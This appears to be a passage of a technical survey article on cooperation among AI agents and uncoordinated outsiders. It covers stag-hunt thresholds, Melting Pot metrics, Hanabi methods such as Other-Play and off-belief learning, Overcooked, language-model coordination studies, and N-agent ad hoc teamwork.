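# Cooperative AI agents among uncoordinated people and machines

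## Terms and measures for cooperating agents among outsiders

Many AI systems consist of several agents, which are programs that observe their surroundings and choose actions in pursuit of a goal. Examples include robots in a warehouse and teams of language-model agents, which are large language models that act through tools and messages to carry out a task. A designer who sets the behaviour of every member can make such a team cooperate, but the team usually has to work among people and other companies' programs that have made no agreement with it. Experiments and game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can each help show whether the cooperation survives among these outsiders and who bears the losses if it fails.

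A small driving experiment in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) shows that agents can fail to coordinate even when they share a goal. The researchers took two copies of OpenAI's language model GPT-3.5 and gave each a little extra training on questions and answers about traffic rules. One copy learned a US rule to pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other learned an Indian rule to pull over to the left. GPT-4 Vision, a model that can interpret images, then described simulated scenes to both drivers, in which an ambulance came up from behind on a two-lane road. Each driver chose a move, such as changing to the right lane or holding its speed. Their conflicting moves blocked the ambulance in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies of GPT-3.5 without the extra training.

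Either rule clears the road if every driver follows it, so the problem came from mixing the rules. The size of the gap is less certain than the mechanism, because the comparison group was untrained drivers rather than pairs that had learned the same rule. Some of the difference between 5% and 77.5% may come from the extra training itself. Hammond and colleagues also note that real driving involves complex sensors and continuous control, while their drivers only chose from a list of moves.

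### Controlled agents and outsiders

A *controlled agent* is one whose behaviour the designer sets so that it cooperates with the designer's other agents. An *outsider* is any person or program in the same environment that the designer does not control and that has not agreed on a plan with the controlled agents. Together they form a *mixed population*, and the *controlled share* is the fraction of its members that are controlled agents. The division goes back to 1996, when Brafman and Tennenholtz, in *On Partially Controlled Multi-Agent Systems*, took control engineering's distinction between events an engineer can and cannot control and applied it to agents. They asked how a designer might steer the whole system through the controllable agents alone. *Hypernetwork-based approach for optimal composition design in partially controlled multi-agent systems* (2025) considers how many controlled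 agents to buy, since adding more tends to improve the system, but each costs money and the gains diminish.

The designer sets an agent's *policy*, the rule by which it chooses actions from what it has observed. Some designers write the policy by hand. Others use *reinforcement learning*, training the policy by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. Agents that learn together can grow used to one another's habits, so researchers distinguish *self-play* scores, obtained with partners from the same training run, from *cross-play* scores, obtained with partners from a different one. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) reports that agents that perform well within a jointly trained team often perform poorly with new teammates, a pattern familiar from the card game Hanabi and the cooking game Overcooked.

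Outsiders differ in what they want and in what they know. Four kinds call for different treatment.

Some outsiders share the controlled agents' goal but follow other conventions, as the two drivers did. Research on this case is called *ad hoc teamwork*, which means cooperating with unfamiliar teammates without agreeing on a plan beforehand. Mirsky and colleagues give the example of drop-in soccer, where some or all of the players on a team are strangers. A player cannot assign roles before kick-off or change how teammates play, but can count on all of them wanting to win. Teammates may also have their own goals, as long as these do not conflict with the shared one.

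Self-interested outsiders pursue their own reward. They do not aim to harm the controlled agents, and they go along with a plan whenever doing so increases their reward.

Some outsiders are unaware of the group. A motorist who mistakes the automated car ahead for an ordinary one will react to its speed and position, but cannot take into account a plan they haven't noticed. The controlled agents can influence such outsiders only through visible behaviour, not through promises or threats.

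Finally, some outsiders exploit the group. Brafman and Tennenholtz imagine a shared warehouse in which robots follow a rule to return each tool to its storage place. The rule works well until a new designer, pressed by corporate bosses for better performance, programs a robot to skip the return trip. That robot saves time, but the others fail at their tasks because the tools are missing. Even a simple robot can exploit the group this way if its designer knows that everyone else keeps the rule.

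These kinds overlap in practice. A commuter can be both self-interested and unaware, and a self-interested outsider may become an exploiter after learning how the controlled agents behave. The distinction still matters for predicting how problems will change over time. Hammond and colleagues call a failure among agents with the same goal *miscoordination* and a failure among agents with different goals *conflict*. They expect miscoordination to ease as AI systems get better at communicating and reasoning about others, except where decisions take a split second or communication requires too many resources. Conflict may instead get worse, since more capable agents also pursue selfish incentives more effectively.

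### Conventions and dilemmas

Giving way to an ambulance is a *coordination game*, a situation in which each participant does best by fitting in with what the others do. Everyone pulling right and everyone pulling left are both *equilibria* of this game, combinations of choices from which no participant gains by changing only its own choice. A *convention* is a way of coordinating that participants follow because they expect others to follow it, though other ways would also work. The philosopher David Hume's example was two men who row a boat in a common stroke although they have never promised each other anything.

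In a *social dilemma*, each participant gains by not cooperating, although all do better if all cooperate than if none do. Brafman and Tennenholtz give payoffs for the two-agent case, the prisoner's dilemma. If both agents cooperate, each gets 2. If only one cooperates, it loses 10 and the other gets 10. If neither cooperates, each loses 5. Not cooperating is better whether the partner cooperates (10 instead of 2) or not (a loss of 5 instead of 10), so an outsider doesn't need to guess what its partner will do.

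Adding controlled agents therefore does not help by itself. With these payoffs, an outsider who meets partners at random gains 5 by breaking the rule if nobody else keeps it, and this gain rises steadily to 8 if everybody else does. So the outsider is more tempted to break the rule when the controlled agents are more dependable. Repeated meetings can change this, because partners can then retaliate.

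In a coordination game, by contrast, a self-interested outsider will cooperate if it expects enough others to do so. How many is enough?

### A stag hunt with outsiders

The standard game for this question is the stag hunt, which comes from a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a deer only if they all stay at their posts, but each is tempted to chase a passing hare. *The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms, 2001) turns the story into a two-player game with the following payoffs.

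| A player's choice | Partner plays Stag | Partner plays Hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 4 | 0 |
| Hare | 3 | 3 |

Both players choosing Stag is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing Hare. The Stag equilibrium is *payoff dominant*, meaning it is the best equilibrium for everyone. The Hare equilibrium is *risk dominant*, meaning it is the safer choice under uncertainty about the other player. The usual test for risk dominance is to suppose that the partner chooses by tossing a coin, in which case Stag yields 2 on average and Hare yields 3. Skyrms stresses that rational players can still reach the Stag equilibrium but need some trust to do so.

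If a player expects a fraction *p* of partners to choose Stag, then Stag yields 4*p* on average, while Hare yields 3 for certain. Stag is therefore the better choice when *p* is above 3/4, and the player is indifferent at exactly 3/4. *Effects of sampling interaction partners and competitors in evolutionary games* (2018) gives the general rule that this threshold equals the value of a hare divided by the value of a stag. In a population where successful choices spread, Stag becomes more common if its share starts above the threshold and dies out if it starts below.

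Suppose that a share *a* of the hunters are controlled agents who always play Stag, and that everybody meets everybody else at random. If 40% of the outsiders start with Stag, the proportion of Stag players in the population is 0.4(1 − *a*) + *a* = 0.4 + 0.6*a*. This has to reach 0.75, so *a* must be at least 0.35/0.6, or 58.3%. If no outsider starts with Stag, *a* must be at least 75%.

| Outsiders who start with Stag | Controlled share needed |
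|---|---|
| 0% | 75% |
| 20% | 68.8% |
| 40% | 58.3% |
| 60% | 37.5% |
| 75% | 0% |

Small differences near the threshold have large effects. If 40% of outsiders still start with Stag and half of the population is controlled, 70% of all players start with Stag. Stag then pays 2.8 on average, a little less than Hare, so the outsiders gradually switch to Hare. Once they all have, a controlled agent meets another Stag player only half of the time and earns 2 on average. If 60% of the population is controlled, 76% of all players start with Stag, which then pays 3.04 on average. The remaining outsiders switch to Stag, and everyone ends up earning 4, twice what the controlled agents earn when they are half of the population.

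The calculation assumes that outsiders care about their own payoff and can learn how common Stag is, but people are less predictable than that. Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020), in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, pooled eight earlier experiments with 970 participants. In the experiments with payoffs equivalent to those above, about 60% of participants chose Stag in the first round and 56% in the eighth. By the eighth round, everybody chose Stag in some sessions and nobody did in others, whereas a simple reading of the threshold predicts that Stag would collapse from a start of 60%. This split fits a game with two equilibria fairly well, but it means that 58.3% is a benchmark, not a forecast for any particular group.

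Dal Bó and colleagues also found that people's choices depend on more than risk dominance. People chose Stag more often when a wider range of beliefs justified it. In the game above, that range is narrow because a player should switch to Hare once the chance of meeting a Hare player exceeds one in four. A designer can therefore encourage cooperation without adding more controlled agents if it is possible to reduce the loss from failed cooperation or increase the gain from successful cooperation.

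*Equilibrium selection* is the process by which a population ends up at one equilibrium rather than another. Skyrms reports that if players adapt to one another and occasionally make random mistakes, a population that pairs up at random will spend almost all of its time hunting hare rather than cooperating to hunt stag. He also finds that if players can learn whom to hunt with, stag hunters find one another and prosper, and others begin to imitate them. Whether these results apply to language models is an open question. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026) notes that such theories are useful reference points but do not establish that language-model agents form and revise beliefs in the same way.

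### Three results to measure

The stag hunt also shows why a single score is not enough. Suppose that half of the population is controlled and every outsider plays Hare. The controlled agents earn 2 each and the outsiders earn 3, so the group average is 2.5. With no cooperative agents and everyone playing Hare, the average would have been 3. Below the threshold, steadfast cooperation lowers the group average, and the cooperators take the whole loss.

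The *loss from mixing* is how much worse the controlled agents, or the whole group, do among outsiders than the controlled agents do among themselves. Controlled Stag players on their own earn 4 each, so here the loss is 2 for each controlled agent and 1.5 on average for the group. Measuring the loss requires a trial without outsiders. Melting Pot, a set of test environments for groups of learning agents, includes such a trial, in which copies of a single policy fill every place. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) calls this the universalization mode.

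For outsiders, the natural comparison is with how they would have done if the controlled agents had never arrived. In the stag hunt, they would have earned 3, the same as they earn now.

The main score in Melting Pot is the average reward of the agents under test, excluding the "background" players they meet. Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022), in *Melting Pot 2.0*, defend this choice on practical grounds. For example, a total over all players would always be zero in games where one side's gain is the other's loss. But for practical applications they recommend also measuring the background players' average reward, because harm to those players may be a sign that the agents would harm people. They also suggest checking whether gains and losses fall evenly among the background players.

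An average over the whole group can hide a transfer from one part of it to another. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tests current language models with a game in which six players start with 40 units each and contribute to a common pool over ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120, each player keeps whatever they have not contributed. If it falls short, a catastrophe may destroy everyone's remaining units. If all six players contribute 20, the pool reaches its target and each keeps 20. If three controlled agents contribute 30 each and three outsiders contribute 10 each, the pool still reaches 120, but each controlled agent keeps 10 and each outsider keeps 30. The success rate and the average are the same in both cases, although in the second 30 units have moved from the controlled agents to the outsiders.

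Huynh and colleagues prove that this holds generally in their game. When the pool reaches its target, the player who contributes less earns more, by exactly the difference in contributions. When the pool falls short, the expected gap shrinks in proportion to the chance of catastrophe, but it still favors the player who contributes less unless catastrophe is certain.

Measuring only the controlled agents also has a weakness, because a high score may have nothing to do with cooperation. *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) examined the entries of 23 teams in a contest that used Melting Pot. The top entries were more likely to do well in scenarios that did not require cooperative abilities, and some lower-scoring entries showed stronger cooperative abilities. The winning team had reportedly written fixed instructions for particular environments.

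Good results in self-play are weak evidence too, because among copies of itself, a model that always contributes its share can look just like one that has weighed the stakes. Of the five models that Huynh and colleagues tested, four contributed roughly an equal share at every positive level of risk, but four of the five also contributed when the risk was zero and contributing only lost them money. When the researchers placed a model with five scripted partners who never contributed, the target was out of reach and the best reply was to contribute nothing, but no model consistently did that.

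Tests with strangers give a better picture if they vary the controlled share. Melting Pot does this by putting the agents under test sometimes in the majority and sometimes in the minority. In the majority, they have to keep cooperating with each other around a few strangers, while in the minority they may have to recognise and adopt the strangers' conventions. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, applied the same design to language-model agents from 25 teams, in settings such as haggling, strikes and choosing a pub with friends. The average score was 0.426 on a scale from 0 to 1. Expected scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower when a scenario called for coordination or for following a convention. All the teams had to use Gemma 2, a small model from 2024, so these scores are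 a poor guide to how well current systems would do. Several teams also reported that their agents did markedly better in the practice scenarios than in the final ones, and this drop in unfamiliar company may persist longer than the low scores.

The make-up of the population can reverse a ranking of models. Huynh and colleagues calculated which of their five models would spread if agents copied whoever earned more. In a population of six agents, all playing in one group, the model that contributed least had the advantage, and groups reached the target less often. In larger populations that mixed at random, a model that contributed exactly its fair share had the advantage when the risk was moderate or high.

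## Hanabi and Overcooked agents with unfamiliar partners

The two drivers who blocked the ambulance shared a goal but had learned different conventions. Researchers have studied this kind of failure closely in the card game Hanabi and the cooking game Overcooked. All players on a team receive the same score, so if an agent does well with its training partner and badly with a stranger, a conflict of interest cannot be the reason. The problem of coordinating with an unfamiliar partner is known as *zero-shot coordination*. Mirsky and colleagues treat it as the special case of ad hoc teamwork in which every player has the same reward.

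### Private codes in Hanabi

Hanabi players see every hand except their own. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, numbered from 1 to 5, and the team tries to build a stack of each colour in ascending order. On each turn, a player can play a card, discard one, or use one of eight shared hint tokens to tell a partner which of their cards have a particular colour or number. If a player plays a card out of order, the team loses one of its three lives. Each correctly played card earns a point, up to 25, but under the usual research rules a team that loses all its lives scores zero.

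Hints are scarce, so players try to get more out of each one than its literal content. In *Off-Belief Learning*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) give the example of a player who learns from a hint that a card is green. This is *grounded* information, which is true whatever the partner meant by the hint. If the players have agreed to name a card's colour only when the card is ready to play, then "green" also means "play this card". People work out many such meanings by considering what other players believe and intend, which *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) notes they do from their first game.

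In self-play, both agents change during training, so a hint can come to mean anything, as long as both attach the same meaning to it. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of a "blue" hint that tells the partner to play the first card from the left. Another training run may give the same hint a different meaning. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) found that one agent hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", while an agent from another run took the same hint to mean "play your second card".

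Such misunderstandings greatly reduce scores. Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with the best self-play method of the time. The agents averaged 23.97 points with their training partners but only 2.52 with one another.

### The lever game and Other-Play

The same 2020 paper uses a simpler game to explain the problem. Two strangers each choose one of ten levers without talking, and they earn a reward only if they choose the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth.

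Self-play agents learn to pull one of the nine better levers together, so they earn 1 in training. These nine levers are indistinguishable, so each training run settles on one by chance. Agents from separate runs match one time in nine and earn about 0.11 on average. If both players choose the distinctive lever, they earn 0.9 every time.

Suppose that a fraction *q* of partners reason this way and choose the distinctive lever, while the rest spread evenly over the other nine. The distinctive lever then yields 0.9*q* on average and any other lever yields (1 − *q*)/9, so the distinctive lever is better once *q* exceeds about 11%, much lower than the 75% threshold in the stag hunt. However, self-play agents never choose the distinctive lever, so an agent that chooses it scores nothing with them.

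*Other-Play* turns this reasoning into a training method. The designer lists the game's symmetries, which are ways of relabelling the game that leave its rules and rewards unchanged. Hanabi's five colours are interchangeable, so they can be relabelled in 120 ways. In each training game, each agent receives its own random relabelling, so a card that looks blue to one agent may look red to the other. The agents learn by ordinary reinforcement learning. A code in which "blue" means "play your first card" now fails in most games, because the partner usually sees another colour. Agents can still use a hint's literal content, because the hint points out the same cards under any relabelling.

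Self-play chooses policies π₁ and π₂ to maximise J(π₁, π₂), their expected score together. Other-Play maximises the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all relabellings φ. Hu and colleagues prove that if two designers have no shared labels to rely on and both use Other-Play, neither gains by switching to another training method. They also prove that no other pair of training methods with this property gives a higher expected score.

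Researchers tested Other-Play in Hanabi with and without an extra training task, in which the agent predicts whether each of its cards is playable, discardable or unknown.

| Training method | Average with training partner | Average with separately trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play and Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play and card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
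| All three | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Combining Other-Play with card prediction reduced the loss from mixing agents from about 21 points to 2, with almost no drop in self-play scores. Card prediction alone helped slightly more than Other-Play alone, so Other-Play accounts for only part of the improvement. The researchers think the prediction task encourages agents to act on grounded information.

Hu and colleagues then recruited 20 people from a board game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each played one game with the best Other-Play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. Teams averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent, counting points earned before a team lost all its lives. Teams lost all their lives in 45% of games with the Other-Play agent and 85% with the self-play agent. Two different people played each deck, one with each agent, and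 the Other-Play agent scored higher on 15 of the 20 decks and tied on two. This is good evidence that Other-Play agents work better with people than self-play agents do, although 15.75 is far below what the agents score with each other.

Other-Play has two main weaknesses. The designer must know the symmetries in advance, and Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) point out in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* that finding them is computationally hard. Relabelling also removes only the codes that depend on labels. One Other-Play agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". That code works equally well under all 120 relabellings, so the training had no effect on it.

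### Off-belief learning

Private codes arise from the way an agent interprets its partner's actions, and "Off-Belief Learning" (Hu et al., 2021) changes that interpretation. When the agent considers the game so far, it assumes that an imaginary player made all the earlier moves at random. A random player's choice of hint reveals nothing about what that player knows or wants, so the agent can use only the hint's literal content.

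When the agent plans ahead, it assumes that everyone will follow the policy it is currently learning. It therefore expects its partner to act sensibly on the literal content of hints, so it still learns to give useful ones. If it expected future moves to be random as well, it would have no reason to tell its partner anything.

A second neural network learns to guess the agent's hidden cards as if all past play had been random. The training program deals the agent an imaginary hand based on these guesses, simulates the next moves and uses the result to improve the agent's policy.

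The finished policy is called level 1. Training can then start again with level 1 in place of the random player, which produces level 2, and so on. A level 2 agent assumes its partner shares useful facts and avoids bad moves. If the partner passes up a move that looks good, the agent can infer the partner probably knows a reason not to make it.

Hu and colleagues prove that, for fixed settings, each starting policy leads to exactly one new policy, regardless of the random numbers used in training. Designers who agree on the starting policy therefore get compatible agents without exchanging anything else. They also prove that each level does at least as well in self-play as the previous one, apart from an error that the designer can make arbitrarily small.

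A small guessing game shows how much agents give up for this reliability. Alice sees a pet and Bob has to guess whether it is a cat or a dog. A correct guess earns them 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can switch on a light without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob can see the pet. Self-play agents used the light, but it meant "cat" in some runs and "dog" in others, so pairs from separate runs won 10 points about half of the time and lost 10 the other half. Level 1 agents always removed the barrier, so they didn't depend on a code and earned 5 points with every partner, half of the best possible score.

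The Hanabi results include games with an agent trained to imitate human players. The self-play agents came from the earlier paper and had a somewhat different design, so their row is only roughly comparable.

| Training method | With training partner | With separately trained agents | With imitation of human players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
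| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

Agents can score almost 21 points without any conventions, and higher levels recover most of the remaining points. The last column also shows that cross-play between agents trained with the same method is an easier test than play with outsiders. Other-Play agents score nearly 22 with each other, but less than 9 with the agent that imitates human players.

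The proof that off-belief learning leads to a single outcome requires players to take turns. In a game with one simultaneous move, such as the lever game, the method is identical to self-play because there are no past actions to reinterpret. Treating simultaneous moves as hidden turns, as Hu and colleagues suggest, would not help in the lever game, because the second player would assume that the first had pulled a lever at random and would have no reason to prefer any one of the nine better levers. The method also needs a simulator that can deal imaginary hands, and its agents do not develop new conventions with a partner during a game, as people often do.

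### Overcooked and training with varied partners

In 2019, Carroll and colleagues turned the video game Overcooked into a test for AI. Two cooks share a small grid kitchen, where they put ingredients such as onions into pots, wait for the soup to cook, plate it and deliver it. Each delivery rewards both cooks. Unlike Hanabi players, they have no hidden cards to hint about, because both can see the whole kitchen, but self-play agents still did badly with people.

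One reason agents do poorly with unfamiliar partners is that they get used to their training partner's routes and timing. For *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) played with the agents that Carroll and colleagues had put online. Even in the simplest kitchen, a person could confuse the agents by leaving plates on several counters. Some agents stood in a corner, and others kept picking up an onion and putting it down again. The observation is informal, but it includes agents trained with human data.

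Carroll and colleagues' remedy was to train the agent with a partner that imitates humans. They first trained a network to imitate the players in recorded human games, then trained the agent to respond as well as possible to that network. This approach requires enough recordings, because an imitator often plays badly in situations its examples didn't cover.

Fictitious Co-Play, which Strouse and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses no human data. The designer trains many self-play agents separately and saves copies of each at several stages of training, so the collection includes clumsy partners as well as skilled ones. A new agent then learns to work with all of them. The method assumes that people will resemble an agent in the collection.

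*Collaborative Decision-Making in Ad Hoc Teams* (Nigam, 2026) describes a related approach that prepares several policies for different teammates. At each step of play, the agent takes the action with the highest estimated contribution to the team's reward under any of these policies. The method did much better than the alternatives in Overcooked, but Nigam reports that it can struggle when the set of policies contains no relevant skills.

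Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) compared many of these methods in Hanabi in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*. They used 101,096 two-player games from the website hanab.live to build artificial partners that play like people. A network first learned to imitate the recorded moves, then improved through self-play with a penalty for departing from the human style. The partners predicted a person's exact move 63% of the time. The researchers keep them on their own server and allow each entrant 1,000 test games, to stop other teams from training on them directly. They released only 1,858 of the games for training.

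| Method | Average score with human-like partners |
|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 21.04 |
| Best response to an imitation of people | 19.41 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 14.01 |
| Other-Play | 13.91 |
| Self-play | 10.16 |
| DeepSeek-R1, a language model, with written conventions | 9.91 |
| DeepSeek-R1 without them | 5.43 |
| Imitation of people alone | 2.12 |

Training with varied partners helped, but less than training with a good imitation of people did. The Fictitious Co-Play agent practised with 144 saved partners, and the researchers had the resources for only one training run. The amount of human data also mattered. When Dizdarević and colleagues gave the best-response method their full set of games, it scored 22.59, almost as much as the human-like partners score with each other. That score is somewhat inflated because the agent and its test partners learned from the same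 games. With the smaller public set, the method did worse than off-belief learning, which uses no human data.

The human-like partners are still a substitute for people, and Dizdarević and colleagues say the ultimate check would be games with human participants. All the recorded games come from players who follow the *H-group conventions*, a written system popular on that website.

### Does Overcooked test coordination?

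An agent can fail with a stranger because the two follow incompatible conventions, or because the stranger leads it into a situation it has never seen. Gessler and colleagues argue that Overcooked mostly tests for the second problem.

Another guessing game about a cat and a dog illustrates the difference. The number of the bulb that lights up is odd for one pet and even for the other, whichever button Alice presses. Bob can always work out the answer, so the players don't need to agree on anything. Self-play agents still failed with new partners because they had only learned about the bulbs that their own partner used.

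To test this explanation in Overcooked, the researchers trained ten agents separately in each kitchen. They regularly paired the agents with each other, saved every tenth situation and used the saved situations as starting points for further training. Each agent still trained only in self-play, so it could not develop shared conventions with the others.

| Kitchen | Ordinary training: own partner / others | Varied starting points: own partner / others |
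|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 / 257 | 259 / 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 / 278 | 277 / 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 / 96 | 269 / 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 / 138 | 200 / 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 / 59 | 184 / 140 |

Two of the Overcooked kitchens pose little difficulty for agents that have not trained together. In the others, agents that practiced in unfamiliar situations overcame much of the difficulty, and their scores with other agents more than doubled in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. The objection is therefore largely right, and a high score in these kitchens is weak evidence that an agent can handle a different convention.

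This is only part of the explanation, though. In Coordination Ring, the gap fell from 118 points to 71 but did not close, partly because the new training also improved self-play. The starting points also came from games among the same ten agents that later served as test partners, and no designer could prepare an agent that well for an unknown person. Robustness still helps in practice, as the plates on the counters showed.

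OvercookedV2 makes it harder for cooks to succeed without coordinating, because each cook can see only nearby squares and the correct recipe may be visible to only one of them. In the Grounded Coordination kitchens, the informed cook can give up some reward to press a button that shows the recipe to the other. The Test-Time kitchens have no such button, so the cooks have to develop a signal during the game, using feedback on whether each delivery was correct. In the Demo Cook kitchens, a cook has to infer the recipe from the ingredients its partner uses.

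Training agents from varied starting points was no longer enough. In the simpler Grounded Coordination kitchen, these agents scored 156 with their own partner and −17 with others. Scores could be negative because wrong deliveries lost points. With others, Other-Play agents scored 4 and Fictitious Co-Play agents scored 46. Gessler and colleagues concluded that the field needed new algorithms that could adapt during a game.

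### Programs written by language models

Better language models achieved much of this without a new training algorithm. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) gave current models the rules of a game and up to two hours to write a program that plays it. They told each model to prepare for independently written partners and to avoid private conventions. The model could test its drafts only in self-play, and the finished program ran without the model's help. The researchers repeated this six times per model, with different wording each time, and paired the resulting programs.

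| OvercookedV2 kitchen | Self-play agents with own partner | Self-play agents with others | Best method in Gessler and colleagues, with others | Programs by Claude Fable 5.1, with others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination, simple | 154 | −55 | 46 | 134 |
| Grounded Coordination, ring | 164 | −12 | 6 | 130 |
| Test-Time, simple | 145 | −81 | 6 | 172 |
| Test-Time, wide | 194 | −30 | 23 | 218 |
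| Demo Cook, simple | 172 | 36 | 112 | 196 |
| Demo Cook, wide | 195 | 40 | 62 | 203 |

When Chirra and colleagues ran another method based on varied partners, it reached 83 in the ring kitchen but no more than 11 in the other five. Programs written by models from different companies also worked well together, and the best results came from pairing those by Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. Some programs signalled a convention, detected when the partner departed from it and then tried to establish a new one.

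Memory of the specific kitchens is unlikely to explain the results. Both Claude models in the test could name all six benchmark kitchens, but GPT-6 Astra could name none, and its programs still beat every earlier method in the table. In two newly designed kitchens, its programs scored 66 and 77 with others, while ordinary self-play agents scored 31 and 36. However, the models may be compatible partly because they learned from similar text, which would help them less with people who think differently.

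The stated objective also mattered. When Chirra and colleagues asked for the highest self-play score instead, the more capable models scored higher with copies of their own program, but the gap between those scores and their scores with others was larger. Greater ability therefore does not ensure cooperation with unfamiliar partners if the designer rewards self-play scores. Weaker models also did much worse. GPT-5.6 Luna, for example, averaged only 4 with others in the wide Test-Time kitchen.

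In Hanabi, the researchers used two kinds of human-like partners. The first came from Dizdarević and colleagues, and the second was the Will-Hanabi bot, which was written by Hanabi enthusiasts and follows the beginner level of the H-group conventions.

| Agent | With partners trained on human games | With the Will-Hanabi bot |
|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, no conventions given | 19.34 | 14.87 |
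| Claude Fable 5.1, conventions given | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Neural network guided by GPT-6 Astra's program | 21.75 | 21.97 |

The off-belief agents did well with one kind of human-like partner and very badly with the other, so a good score with only one kind can be misleading. A written description of the conventions brought the scores of Fable's programs close to the 21.05 that the bot scores with a copy of itself. The description did not help the programs with partners trained on human games, perhaps because people mix conventions from several levels.

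The neural network in the last row combined both approaches by training in self-play with a penalty for departing from the moves that the language model's program would make. It gained a convention that outsiders understood from the program and learned to keep track of hidden cards through long practice. Chirra and colleagues did not test any of these agents with human players and warn against treating the results as evidence of safe or effective coordination with people.

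### Language models that talk to their partners

Unlike coding agents that settle on a program before play begins, many language-model agents have to coordinate as they go, and the evidence on how well they do so is mixed. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) tested whether more than 20 models could choose the same option as a partner without communicating. The models often did as well as people or better by choosing whatever stood out, but consistently failed when what stood out depended on numerical common sense or cultural nuance. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) reports that copies of the same model usually beat a game-theoretic baseline in two-player games, but were far less reliable in teams.

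*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) found that leading models struggled even in very simple games, largely because they misunderstood the coordination problem and reasoned poorly about their partner's beliefs. Chirra and colleagues note that this work used older models such as GPT-5.2, which had only one attempt at any program they wrote. Their own tests suggest that agents need the chance to revise a program to get consistently good results with others, so newer models probably explain only part of the improvement.

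Partners can sort out differences by talking, but they have to notice them first. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) tested 32 language models on mazes in a six-by-six grid. Two agents each received a map with about half the squares hidden, and together the maps showed the whole maze. The agents could talk in any format but had to agree on every move. The score measured how much of the shortest route they completed, with 1 for reaching the goal.

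To separate collaboration from skill at mazes, the researchers also had each model work alone, first with the full map and then with both partial maps. Half of the models solved the full map almost perfectly, and about a third did markedly worse with two partial maps. Almost all of them did even worse when working with a copy of themselves. In one failed attempt, an agent gave positions as row and column, and its partner read them as column and row. The mistake was hard to spot because the start and the goal lay on the diagonal, where both readings give the same position.

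Mixed pairs' scores depended on which model spoke first. OpenAI's o3 and the weaker GPT-4.1 mini averaged 0.77 when o3 opened the conversation and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did. In the examples that Davidson and colleagues examined, o3 began by defining the coordinates, stating the starting position and asking for the missing information. When GPT-4.1 mini began with a vaguer message, o3 partly copied its style and planned only a step or two ahead.

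All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to how often current models would get lost. The experiments do suggest that brief help from a strong model can protect cooperation with a weaker partner. When o3 wrote only the opening message and a weaker model then replaced it, the pair did substantially better than two weak models. o3 could not have passed on the solution in that message, because it had seen only its own half of the map. The longer two weak models had been talking before o3 joined, the less it helped.

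## StarCraft teams with outside members

In most of the Hanabi and Overcooked experiments, one agent meets one unfamiliar partner. When a company sends several robots into a shared warehouse, they have to coordinate with one another as well as with unfamiliar robots. *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Wang, Durugkar and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a box that takes three robots to lift. Two may come from company A and one from company B, while the next box may be lifted by one from A and two from B. Company A can program its own robots, but it doesn't know how many of them will be on a team or how company B's robots behave.

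### Controlling N of M agents

In *N-agent ad hoc teamwork*, a team has M members and a learning algorithm controls N of them. At the start of each episode (one complete attempt at the task), a random procedure X picks N, then draws N controlled agents from a set C and M − N outsiders from a set U. The designer has no influence over X.

All members receive the same reward rₜ at each time step t. The designer looks for the settings θ of the controlled agents' neural networks that maximise

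E[Σₜ γᵗrₜ], where the team comes from X(U, C(θ)).

E is the average over the teams that X may produce and everything that may happen to them, so a policy that does well with two controlled agents and badly with four gets a mediocre result. γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives less weight to later rewards.

If N always equals M, there are no outsiders, and the problem is the usual one of training a whole team together. If N is always 1, the problem is ad hoc teamwork in its original form. Stone and colleagues, quoted by Mirsky and colleagues, challenged the field in 2010 to create a single agent that could work with unknown teammates.

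### Copies and replacements

Wang and colleagues use a small game to show why training one good ad hoc agent and installing it in every robot may not work. Three agents each choose 0 or 1 at the same time, and the team wins if exactly one of them chooses 1. The outsiders choose 1 with probability 1/3, which is the best rule for three identical agents that choose independently.

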